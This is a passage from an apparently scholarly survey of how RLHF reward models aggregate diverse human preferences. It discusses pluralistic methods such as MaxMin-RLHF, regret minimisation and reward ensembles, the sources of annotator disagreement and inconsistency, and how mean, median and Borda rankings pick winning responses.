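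Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 on simulated preferences. In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favored positive film reviews and 20% favored short ones. Training on a single reward produced reviews that were very positive but too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. These two preferences are compatible, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when satisfying one group means making the results worse for the other.

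A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from two groups. When the groups were the same size, a pooled reward model predicted the two groups' choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the majority but 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. The clustering method sorted every annotator correctly after four rounds, though only with two groups of equal size.

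The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favored the trained policy over the original Tulu2-7B.

| Training method | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Pooled, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Pooled, ten A for each B | 55.1% | 45.1% |

MaxMin-RLHF also beat pooled training with equal-sized groups in two other pairs of groups, but by only 1 to 3 percentage points. The test used 50 prompts, so differences that small could easily be due to chance. The large gains are over pooled policies trained on lopsided data, and a developer who knew the groups could get some of those gains by weighting them equally.

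### When the average and the worst-off group favor different answers

Suppose 70% of users want a detailed answer about necklaces and 30% want a brief one. The developer has separate scores for both groups and three possible answers:

| Answer | Score from the 70% | Score from the 30% | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 5 | 2 | 4.1 | 2 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Short | 2 | 5 | 2.9 | 2 |

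The long answer has the highest average utility. The medium answer ranks first under the worst-off rule, which ranks responses by the score from the least satisfied group. Choosing the medium answer means that 70% of users lose two points each so that the other 30% can gain one. The rule doesn't account for the size of the groups, so the result would be the same if only 1% of users wanted a brief answer.

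A trained policy can do better for the worst-off group by varying its answers. MaxMin-RLHF uses expected reward, so a policy that writes the long answer half the time and the short one half the time gives both groups an average of 3.5. This is higher than the medium answer's 3, but each user will get the answer they like less in half of their conversations.

Adding a constant to one group's scores can also change the worst-off rule's choice without changing any votes, which is the weakness described in the case for averaging.

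Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, avoid this problem by using regret, the difference between the best score a group could have had and the score it gets. Adding a constant to a group's scores leaves its regret unchanged. Their rule minimizes the largest regret of any group. In the table, the largest regret is 3 for both the long and the short answer and 2 for the medium one, so the rule picks the medium answer.

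However, regret depends on which other responses are available. Without the short answer, the largest regret is 1 for the long answer and 2 for the medium one, so the rule picks the long answer. This dependence lets the rule ignore added constants without being a weighted sum of scores. The rule still assumes that a one-point loss matters equally to both groups.

In a test with simulated respondents from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, the largest regret was 1.73 for a policy trained this way and 3.18 for one trained with ordinary DPO.

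### Separate scores without annotator records

Many preference datasets don't record who cast each vote, so several methods try to learn separate scores without that information.

Shen and colleagues' method, MiCRo, represents each vote as coming from one of K hidden groups:

P(A preferred to B) = Σₖ wₖ σ(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B))

Each group has its own reward model rₖ, and a small network called a router sets the weights wₖ according to the prompt. The router can give more weight to a reward model that favors accuracy when the prompt is about medicine, and to one that favors humor when the prompt asks for a joke. This first stage needs only ordinary votes.

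In MiCRo's second stage, the router learns how much weight to give each reward model from about 50 examples for each quality, such as clarity. Each example includes a description of what the user wants. Reward models that better predict the recorded choice gain weight. If two start with equal weight and give that choice probabilities of 80% and 40%, their target weights become 67% and 33% at a temperature of 1. When a new user describes what they want, MiCRo combines the reward models' predictions using the router's weights.

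When trained and tested on HelpSteer2, MiCRo was 78.3% accurate on average, compared with 76.3% for a single reward model. On RPR, whose pairs come with criteria such as humor or scientific rigor, the figures were 82.2% and 65.9%. But MiCRo, unlike the single model, had learned from descriptions of what users wanted. Its advantage on RPR shrank to one percentage point when Shen and colleagues trained on a much larger general dataset. The "groups" in these tests were qualities of a response, such as verbosity, so the results don't show that MiCRo can find groups of people.

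The method of Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues treats every vote as a separate goal. It starts with many random candidate reward functions or policies and puts the votes in random order. It keeps the candidates that agree with the first vote, then those that also agree with the second, and continues until one is left or the votes run out. If no remaining candidate agrees with a vote, it skips that vote. Suppose one vote favors the long necklace answer and another the short one. The surviving candidate agrees with whichever vote comes first, so repeating the process with new orders produces candidates for both sides. The method then makes small random changes to the survivors and starts again.

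This needs no annotator records and no assumption about the number of groups. At the end, the developer can use a few choices from a new user to pick the policy that suits that user, or check how a planned policy would affect each candidate group. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, if nobody votes by mistake, the ideal policy for each group is Pareto-optimal, meaning here that it satisfies some combination of votes that no other policy fully satisfies. But a candidate can also survive without representing any real group. With real annotators, it might survive because it agrees with their mistakes.

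*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) builds an ensemble of reward models whose votes split the same way as the annotators' votes, without trying to recover real groups. If 60% of annotators prefer the long answer, reward models with 60% of the total weight should score it higher. The method requires several votes on each pair of answers, but not the voters' identities.

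They train the first reward model on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining errors, adjusting the weights each time. They prove that the number of reward models needed for an average squared error of ε grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, however many annotators there are. On MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets, two to four reward models were often enough to match the vote shares better than any single model that always backs one response. That is a weak comparison, because a single Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels can predict a 60% share exactly. But a policy trained on that model would still write the long answer almost every time, which is the problem the ensemble is meant to solve.

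The developer trains a separate policy on each reward model in the ensemble, and Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use these policies. The developer can show users several answers or a summary of them, let users choose the policy that suits them, or pick a policy at random with probability proportional to its weight. Random selection makes the mix of answers match the mix of opinion, but users get the answer they prefer less often. With a 60/40 split, they get it 52% of the time, compared with 60% if everyone gets the majority's choice.

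### Why a choice among three reveals more than a vote between two

Even a reward model that matches the vote split on every pair of answers doesn't show what groups of annotators exist. Suppose half of annotators rank three answers long, medium, short, and the other half rank them short, medium, long. Every pairwise vote is a tie, as it would be if all six possible rankings were equally common. But with all six rankings, a third of annotators would like the medium answer best, whereas nobody does in the first population.

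Chidambaram and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that are linear in a response's features. If half the annotators weight the features by w and the other half by −w, the share who choose A over B is

½σ(z) + ½σ(−z) = ½

where z is the first half's margin. The result is the same for every pair and every w, so even infinitely many people casting one vote each can't reveal the two groups. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about anonymous votes between two responses. They show which response people prefer overall, but not what lies behind the disagreement.

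Asking each person to choose the best of three responses can solve the problem. Suppose the long, medium and short answers have length scores of 1, 0 and −1, and half the annotators have a weight of 3 on length while the other half have −3. Only 5% of people will choose the medium answer, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent to length. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from economics which shows that such choices determine the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires responses with enough variety in their features, no connection between people's tastes and the responses they see, and a distribution without too many extreme weights. The distribution would also give the average utility of each response.

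Collecting many varied votes from each person works too, but the number of votes needed grows with the number of features, and modern reward models have thousands. Asking people to choose among three responses is a smaller change to data collection. OpenAI's instruction-following project already collected rankings of several responses, though it converted them into pairs.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, and the practical gains so far are modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people who each had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and who each made one choice. Their clustering method was 52% accurate for one of the opposites and 55% for the other when people chose between two options, and 58% for both when people chose among three. Policies trained with the true group labels reached 76% and 77%, so most of the potential improvement was still missing.

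### Can developers find the right groups?

Clustering people by their votes requires more votes per person than many datasets have. If two groups have opposite tastes and each member votes with their group 70% of the time, one vote per person is enough to place 70% of people correctly, five votes 84%, and 15 votes 95%. Advocates of separate scores can reply that they only need to describe the groups, not place every annotator in one. Choices among three responses, or several votes on each pair, provide some of the information needed to describe the groups without requiring many votes from each person.

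Halpern and colleagues note that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that preferences change with context. Someone may want a brief answer about necklaces and a long one about a medical diagnosis. Clustering people by their votes instead of their demographics avoids assuming that age or nationality determines taste, and MiCRo's weights can change with the prompt. But Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that preferences probably lie on a continuum, so the developer partly chooses the number of groups, and that choice affects who counts as worst off. Using only two clusters may merge a small group with unusual needs into a larger one.

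Very small groups may not appear in the data. The larger MaxMin-RLHF experiment trained on 60 simulated annotators. If a developer recruited 60 people at random, a group that made up 1% of users would be missing 55% of the time. Even when such a group is present, a model that ignores it scores almost as well on standard measures. Leaving a 1% group out of an otherwise perfect ensemble adds at most 0.0001 to the squared error that Halpern and colleagues use, on any pair. Developers can recruit more people from groups they are worried about, but only if they already know which groups those are.

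A small cluster could also consist of careless or malicious annotators, and the worst-off rule might then let them steer the policy. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove the reward models that disagree most with the population while keeping the ensemble fairly well calibrated, but this could also remove a real minority with consistently unusual tastes. Shen and colleagues suggest a more direct safeguard, which is to test each reward model on safety data and switch off any that favor harmful responses.

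### Sharing one policy or personalizing it

Even with perfect separate scores, a developer must still decide what a shared policy should write. Shirali and colleagues would average the scores, Chakraborty and colleagues would maximize the worst-off group's score, and Chidambaram and colleagues would minimize the largest regret. Keeping the scores separate makes this decision visible and reversible. The developer can compare all three rules on the same data, which is impossible once a pooled model has merged the ratings.

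Personalization avoids the decision of how to combine conflicting ratings by giving each user a different policy or score. Halpern and colleagues use only a few reward models because they worry that extreme personalization will reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers. Personalization also requires accurate predictions of what each user wants.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions on 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that met the user's personal criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators rated the first about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the criteria and the second about 1.5. The table shows how often reward models chose the response that met the user's criteria.

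| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, Llama-3.1-8B | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| Best personalized method, Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 67.3% | 67.6% |

Personalized methods beat the Bradley–Terry model by 7 to 10 percentage points in two subjects and by less than one point in the third. No single personalized method was best in all three, and one, PAL, performed close to chance in each.

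Gemini-3-Flash did best without seeing any information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal criteria and what people generally want. It may also have helped that the responses that broke the criteria scored slightly lower for general quality (4.3 to 4.7 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0) and that Gemini-3-Flash had written both responses. Giving standard reward models the user's raw history made their predictions worse.

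The benchmark isn't a fair test of methods that learn from repeated choices, because it has only one question per user and Ma and colleagues had to adapt those methods to it. Its results still suggest that a strong general model can currently predict many personal preferences better than a small model built for personalization.

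## Is disagreement error, difference of taste or absence of a preference?

Suppose three people vote for the long necklace answer and two for the short one. The two might have misread the question, they might like short answers, or they might not care which answer wins and have picked one only because the task required a choice. A developer who thinks the two votes are mistakes will want to average them out or reduce their influence, while one who thinks they express a taste will want the reward model to represent it. If the two people had no preference, it may be better to discard their votes or ask again in a different way.

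When a response has few ratings, the cause of disagreement matters less, because shrinking an unreliable average makes sense whether carelessness or taste made the ratings vary. With a thousand ratings, the developer can ignore disagreement that came from mistakes, but if tastes differ, many users will still dislike the response. For methods that give reliable raters more weight, the cause matters even with few ratings, because these methods can mistake an unusual taste for unreliability.

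### The reasons behind split votes

Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where 39% and 24% of pairs, respectively, had diverging preferences. For HelpSteer2, they treated a one-point difference between an annotator's ratings of the two responses as a slight preference and a larger difference as a clear one. They identified ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then assigned causes to another 50 pairs per dataset to check how well they agreed.

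| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
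| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program) is an example of an underspecified prompt. One response describes the server's qualities in the first person, while the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

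Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. They say factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influence more than 75% of disagreements. The table makes it hard to believe that disagreement is only random noise, but it doesn't measure how often annotators make mistakes. The "errors" in the last row are errors in the responses, which some annotators missed or considered less serious than others did. If an annotator clicks at random on the necklace pair, any resulting split will look like a disagreement about verbosity because one answer is much longer.

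The coders also had to infer the causes of disagreement, and they agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, counting coders as agreeing only if they chose exactly the same set of causes for a pair. Coding pairs on which annotators agreed would be a useful check. If 40% of those pairs also differed noticeably in length, verbosity would be a poor explanation for the disagreements.

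Another way to look for taste is to compare subjects. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.50 in law and regulation and 0.48 in science and technology, but 0.37 in daily life and 0.35 in the arts. Differences in taste would produce this pattern, but so would random error if experts find reports on the arts harder to judge. A kappa of 0.50 is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so experts often disagree even on subjects where they can check many of the claims.

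### Ratings with no preference behind them

The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions on different occasions were often only weakly related. Many people apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that RLHF data contain many such "non-attitudes", as well as constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, and improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, before deciding how to combine the remaining ratings.

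An analysis of PRISM found 683 cases where one participant had scored responses to nearly identical prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of them (20%). In 71 of those 136, the responses also differed, so the participant may have had a good reason to score them differently. In 44, the prompt, the response and the model that wrote it were all the same. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54.

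Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as results of confusion or inattention, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. These figures don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because the team selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. Even the 20% figure is uncertain, since the team found inconsistencies in 55% of a much larger set of pairs with the same similarity threshold, as reported in an appendix. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes, which is reasonable but close to true by definition.

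In their second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a differently worded version 0.

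This inconsistency mostly canceled out for two of the three pairs, whose average ratings differed by 0.0 and 1.1 points. On the reactor pair, the averages were 80 and 65. A larger sample would fix inconsistencies that cancel out, but not a reaction to wording that many people share.

The paper claims that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by more than 13 points, but its analysis supports a weaker claim. The 13 points are the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half, so keeping only the more consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

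The evidence for changed verdicts comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws five annotators and takes their majority vote. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, but drawing only from the less consistent half also changed it on 11. Annotators may have been almost evenly split on some of those prompts. The appendix gives these counts without a percentage, so they are hard to match to the 18.6%.

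The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It doesn't use repeated ratings of the same prompt. For each annotator and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, it is

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / expected variance of equally many of that person's ratings drawn at random

An annotator who gives every prompt about self-injury a harm rating of 90 will look more consistent than one who gives lower ratings when the user wants to avoid the risks, even though Ghafouri and colleagues expect thoughtful raters to make that distinction. They found that less consistent annotators saw less harm overall (a correlation of −0.65) and interpret this as a bias in unstable judgements. The correlation could also arise partly because those annotators were distinguishing between mild and serious requests. It is unclear from the paper whether removing them would produce a better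 reward model.

Even if some people really have no preference, discarding their votes can make the reward less accurate. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for indifferent people, whose votes should split evenly. Suppose 80% of users are indifferent between the necklace answers and the other 20% prefer the long one by a margin of 2. The average margin is 0.4. If everyone votes, the long answer gets 58% of the votes and the pooled margin is 0.31, slightly below the average. If the developer discards the indifferent votes, the pooled margin becomes 2, five times the average.

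Discarding votes makes more sense when people clicked without reading, because they may have a preference that their vote doesn't record. It also makes sense when indifferent people follow a habit, such as always choosing the longer response, because habits that many annotators share don't cancel out when votes are combined.

### When several responses are acceptable

A split vote can also hide agreement. If a user asks when Malaysia became independent, a chatbot could say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Annotators who have to choose one answer may split even if nearly all of them would accept either.

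*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) let people accept as many responses as they liked. Twenty Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts based on topics from Malaysian online discussions. Three participants marked each of a prompt's three responses as acceptable or not and gave a brief reason. For 85 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two of the responses, but a method that trains on a single preferred response would treat the others as rejected.

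The 79% is no evidence that participants agreed about which responses were acceptable. They accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If each judgement had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, 72% of responses would have won at least two of their three votes, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such responses.

The written reasons are more helpful. On a prompt about expressing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a response with practical advice. Two also accepted a response that balanced moral principle against career obligations, and valued its realistic options. But Chua and colleagues present such cases as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often people had good reasons for accepting several responses.

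Participants in the study accepted at least two of the three responses 70% of the time, though they may still have preferred one of them. A developer who collects only forced choices can't tell a narrow preference between two acceptable responses from a choice between a good response and a bad one. Allowing ties would help, as would asking raters whether each response is acceptable.

### Errors that raters share

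Raters can also agree because they make the same mistake, which makes them look more reliable. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress and repeated exposure to distressing material might change what annotators reward. For example, strained annotators might increasingly favor responses that offer immediate emotional validation over ones that move on to advice.

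Suppose a fraction f of votes come from people in such a state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the validating response by δ. If its normal share of the vote is p₀, the new share is

p₀ + fδ

With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. The margin rises from 0 to 0.12, and PPO with β = 0.1 would multiply the validating response's starting odds by 3.3. More votes collected under the same conditions would only make the estimate of 53% more precise.

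These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data from preference raters. The evidence that data workers experience severe strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling. The most direct test would be to check whether annotators' preference for validating responses grows with their exposure to distressing content, but only the companies have the records this requires. If the effect exists, methods that detect disagreement could miss it completely.

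### Asking the same people again

Finding a sensible reason for a disagreement doesn't show that the raters have stable preferences. Someone might choose the long necklace answer on Monday and the short one on Thursday. If two such people disagree, a coder can sensibly attribute it to the difference in length, even though neither of them consistently prefers long or short answers.

Inconsistency doesn't prove error either. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes an annotator who prefers sentence A to B and B to C because of their grammar, but prefers C to A because it is more fluent. The choices form a circle because the annotator changed criteria, but each one is reasonable.

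Repeated judgements can separate inconsistency within people from differences between them. Let W be the chance that one person makes the same choice on two occasions, and B the chance that two different people make the same choice. If people's choices are independent from one occasion to the next, then for any pair of responses

W − B = 2 × (variance between people in their chance of choosing A)

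Let W be the probability that one person makes the same choice when asked twice, and B the probability that two different people make the same choice. If everyone has the same chance of choosing A, W equals B, and all the disagreement comes from inconsistency within people. If everyone always repeats their choice, W is 1, and all the disagreement comes from differences between people. The usual agreement rate is B alone, so we can't use it to distinguish these two cases.

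*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) estimates W for chatbot answers. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, though with so few pairs that difference could be due to chance. A switch from a preference to "about the same" counted as a change, so a forced choice would probably have given a higher figure.

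A W of 68% would result if people chose the response they usually prefer 80% of the time. Two people with the same preferences would then also agree only 68% of the time. Early RLHF projects reported agreement of about 63 to 77% between people choosing from two responses, so inconsistency alone could in principle explain most of that disagreement. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks were different. We can't calculate B from the memory study, because each participant judged answers to their own questions.

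The best evidence on both quantities comes from moral choices, not chatbot responses. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, they recruited 82 people and showed them six scenarios, mixed in with many others, up to 20 times each over two weeks. They varied the positions of the patients and the order of the details to make the repeats harder to recognize.

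In one scenario, people chose the first of two patients 53% of the time. On average, each person chose the patient they more often favored 86% of the time. That figure would have been about 60% if everyone had had a 53% chance of choosing the first patient on every occasion. Most people therefore had a real preference, but they didn't all prefer the same patient. Across the three contested scenarios, the published averages and standard deviations imply that stable differences between people account for roughly 55 to 60% of the variance in choices, and inconsistency within people accounts for the rest.

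If preferences about chatbot responses were like choices about who receives a kidney, noise and taste would each explain a substantial part of the disagreement. Separate scores could then capture real differences between people. But a model that predicts the spread of opinion from one vote per person would exaggerate those differences, because it would also count each person's inconsistency as disagreement. Preferences about chatbot responses may well be less stable than the kidney choices, since most people have less reason to think hard about the length of an answer.

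People can also change their minds for good reasons. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated scenarios about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when a scenario involved more trade-offs. The study also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which independent random mistakes wouldn't explain.

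Some participants came to base their decisions on fewer facts about the patients, while others varied without a clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that result from reflection but not those caused by fatigue. Choices alone don't show which kind of change occurred, because someone who considers fewer facts might have settled on a principle or lost interest. These participants may also be steadier than most, because only a third of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed three sessions.

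No published study appears to have measured both W and B for preferences between chatbot responses. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several people's judgements of each item but no planned repeats by the same person. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate how similar pairs of responses were, then showed them the same pairs again in reverse order and found their judgements stable. But people may rate similarity more consistently than they judge which response is better.

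A suitable experiment wouldn't have to be very large. If 100 people judged the same 50 pairs twice, a few days apart, they would make 10,000 judgements, about a quarter of the number in MultiPref. The share of people who repeated their choice on any one pair would have a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points. Reversing the order of the responses would expose people who favor whichever comes first, and allowing ties would identify those who are indifferent. A third session would help separate gradual changes of mind from random variation, because people whose views were shifting would agree with themselves more between neighboring sessions than between the first and last.

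Developers can also repeat some items during ordinary data collection. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, and estimate that this adds 5 to 10% to the cost. They would choose the repeated items at random, which is enough to find annotators who contradict themselves. If every annotator repeated the same pairs instead, the developer could estimate both W and B without collecting more judgements.

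## How the spread of votes changes which response comes out best

Suppose repeated judgements showed that users have stable but different preferences about the necklace answers. The reward model would still score one answer highest, and a policy trained on it would mostly write that kind of answer. That answer could be a compromise, the favorite of the larger group, or one that nobody minds much. Which it is depends on how quickly people's satisfaction falls as an answer moves away from what they want, and on how the reward model combines their judgements.

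In a simple model of this effect, all possible responses lie on a line, ordered here by length, and each user has an ideal length. Users like a response less the further its length is from their ideal. Real responses differ in many other ways, so calculations with this model illustrate the effect but are not findings about real raters.

### The mean and the median

Suppose a user's dissatisfaction is the squared distance between the response's length x and their ideal θ. Average satisfaction is then

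−average of (x − θ)² = −(x − m)² − v

where m is the mean of the users' ideals and v is their variance. The spread v lowers the score of every response by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The best length is m, however much users disagree.

If dissatisfaction is instead proportional to distance, the best length is the median of the users' ideal lengths. Suppose five users want 50, 60, 80, 110 and 350 words. The best length is the mean, 130 words, under squared distance and the median, 80 words, under absolute distance. If the last user wanted 1,000 words, the mean would rise to 260 and the median would stay at 80.

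Squared distance gives that user so much influence because it assumes that each extra word of error hurts more than the one before. Going from 200 words too short to 300 adds five times as much dissatisfaction as going from the perfect length to 100 words too short. The choice of distance measure also matters when 60% of users want the 356-word necklace answer and 40% want the 53-word one. The best length is then 235 words with squared distance and 356 with absolute distance.

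### Which length wins a vote

Votes between two responses also favor the median if people have what economists call single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one ideal and likes responses less as they get further from it in either direction. The response at the median ideal then beats or ties every other response. Against a longer response, it gets the votes of everyone whose ideal is at or below the median, which is at least half the voters. The same argument works against a shorter one.

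Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, presents this condition as a way to make voting strategy-proof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. The user who wants 350 words can't move the median by claiming to want 1,000.

The condition fails if someone wants either a quick reply or a thorough one and likes a medium answer least. Suppose three people rank the answers as follows:

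- long, medium, short
- medium, short, long
- short, long, medium

Long beats medium, medium beats short, and short beats long, each by two votes to one. No answer wins all its votes.

Even with single-peaked preferences, a pooled reward model may not rank the median response first, because it ranks responses by their Borda counts. Suppose 60% of users want 50 words and 40% want 150, and the dataset contains responses of 50, 150, 200 and 220 words. The 50-word response is the median and gets 60% of the votes against each of the others, so its Borda count is 0.6. The 150-word response gets 40% of the votes against the 50-word one and all the votes against the two longer ones, so its count is 0.8 and the model ranks it first. If the dataset had only the 50-word and 150-word responses, the model would rank the 50-word one first.

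### When compromise fails

With squared distance, the best response to two equally large groups is always halfway between them, even if they want completely different things. This is hard to believe for large differences. Someone who wanted two sentences might be almost as unhappy with 300 words as with 400. A bell curve represents this kind of preference:

satisfaction = e^(−(x − θ)² / (2w²))

A user's satisfaction is 1 when the response matches their ideal, 0.61 at a distance of w from it, and 0.14 at 2w. The width w therefore measures how tolerant people are.

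Suppose two groups of equal size have ideals a distance D apart. The midpoint gives the highest average satisfaction only if D is at most 2w. When D is larger, average satisfaction dips at the midpoint and has a peak on either side, and the peaks quickly approach the groups' ideals as D grows. When D is 2.5w, each peak is already 88% of the way from the midpoint to the nearer ideal.

| Distance between the groups | Average satisfaction at the midpoint | Average satisfaction at one group's ideal |
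|---|---|---|
| w | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 2w | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 3w | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 4w | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The two necklace answers differ in length by 303 words. If half of users want each one and w is 200 words, a compromise of about 205 words scores an average satisfaction of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for either original. If w is 100 words, the compromise scores 0.32 and the originals score 0.51. Writing one group's favorite would then be better on average, although the other group would get almost nothing from it.

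People's ideals are equally spread out in both cases, so a developer who knows only how much people disagree can't tell whether to compromise. A bell curve is also hard to tell from squared distance when disagreements are small, because the two curves have nearly the same shape close to the ideal.

### What a variance penalty does

Risk-averse scoring can move the best response even when the spread has no effect on the average. Return to squared distance, and subtract L times the variance of users' satisfaction. Let y be the response's distance from the mean ideal, and let k be the third central moment of the ideals, which is the average cubed difference from their mean. It is positive when a minority wants much longer answers than everyone else. For a response at y, the variance of satisfaction is

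4vy² − 4ky + c

where c is the same for every response. The penalized score is therefore

−y² − v − L(4vy² − 4ky + c)

At the highest score, the slope −2y − 8Lvy + 4Lk equals zero, so

y = 2Lk / (1 + 4Lv)

If opinion is symmetric, k is zero and the best response stays at the mean. But as a response moves away from the mean, its score falls 1 + 4Lv times as fast as it would without the penalty. The penalty therefore strengthens the preference for content near the mean, whereas shrinkage moves an estimated score toward an average.

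If opinion is skewed, the best response moves toward the long tail. Suppose 80% of users want 100 words and 20% want 300. Measured in hundreds of words, the mean ideal is 1.4, v is 0.64 and k is 0.768. With L = 0.5, the shift is 0.34, so the best length rises from 140 to 174 words. Average dissatisfaction is 18% higher at 174 words than at 140, but satisfaction is more equal. As L increases further, the best length approaches 200 words, where both groups are equally dissatisfied and the variance in dissatisfaction is therefore zero.

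The penalty helps the minority here because its members are unusually dissatisfied. In the Pell Grant example, the same kind of penalty hurt the minority because its members rated the grant answer unusually high.

A variance penalty can also bring back a compromise that satisfies nobody. One example is the two equal groups who want 53 and 356 words, with a bell curve and a w of 100. Subtracting the full variance (L = 1) cuts the score of either original answer from 0.51 to 0.26. Both groups give the compromise the same low score, 0.32, so it has no variance to subtract and now comes out best.

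### How pooled votes rank divisive responses

A pooled reward model does not explicitly penalize spread, but its Borda ranking can have a similar effect. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, options are numbered from 0 to 1, and everyone values an option below 0.8 at its own number. Half of the people value a higher option at double its number, and the other half value it at 0. The average utility of each option therefore equals its number, so it is highest at option 1.

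An option just below 0.8 beats nearly all the options below 0.8, which make up 80% of the total. Against the other 20%, it gets the votes of the half of raters who value those options at 0. Its Borda count is therefore 0.8 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.9.

Option 1 gets only half the votes against options below 0.8, which contributes 0.4 to its count. Against the rest, half of the people prefer it and the other half see a tie, which contributes another 0.15, for a total of 0.55.

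| Option | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Just below 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.55 |

With unlimited votes, a pooled model would therefore rank option 1 below every option between 0.45 and 0.8. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a standard model on the simulated comparisons, its scores closely matched the Borda counts and differed from average utility.

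Option 1 ranks lower because an option such as 0.7 wins unanimously against weaker options, while option 1 never gets more than half the votes against any of them. A direct vote wouldn't explain this ranking, because option 1 ties with almost every option below 0.8.

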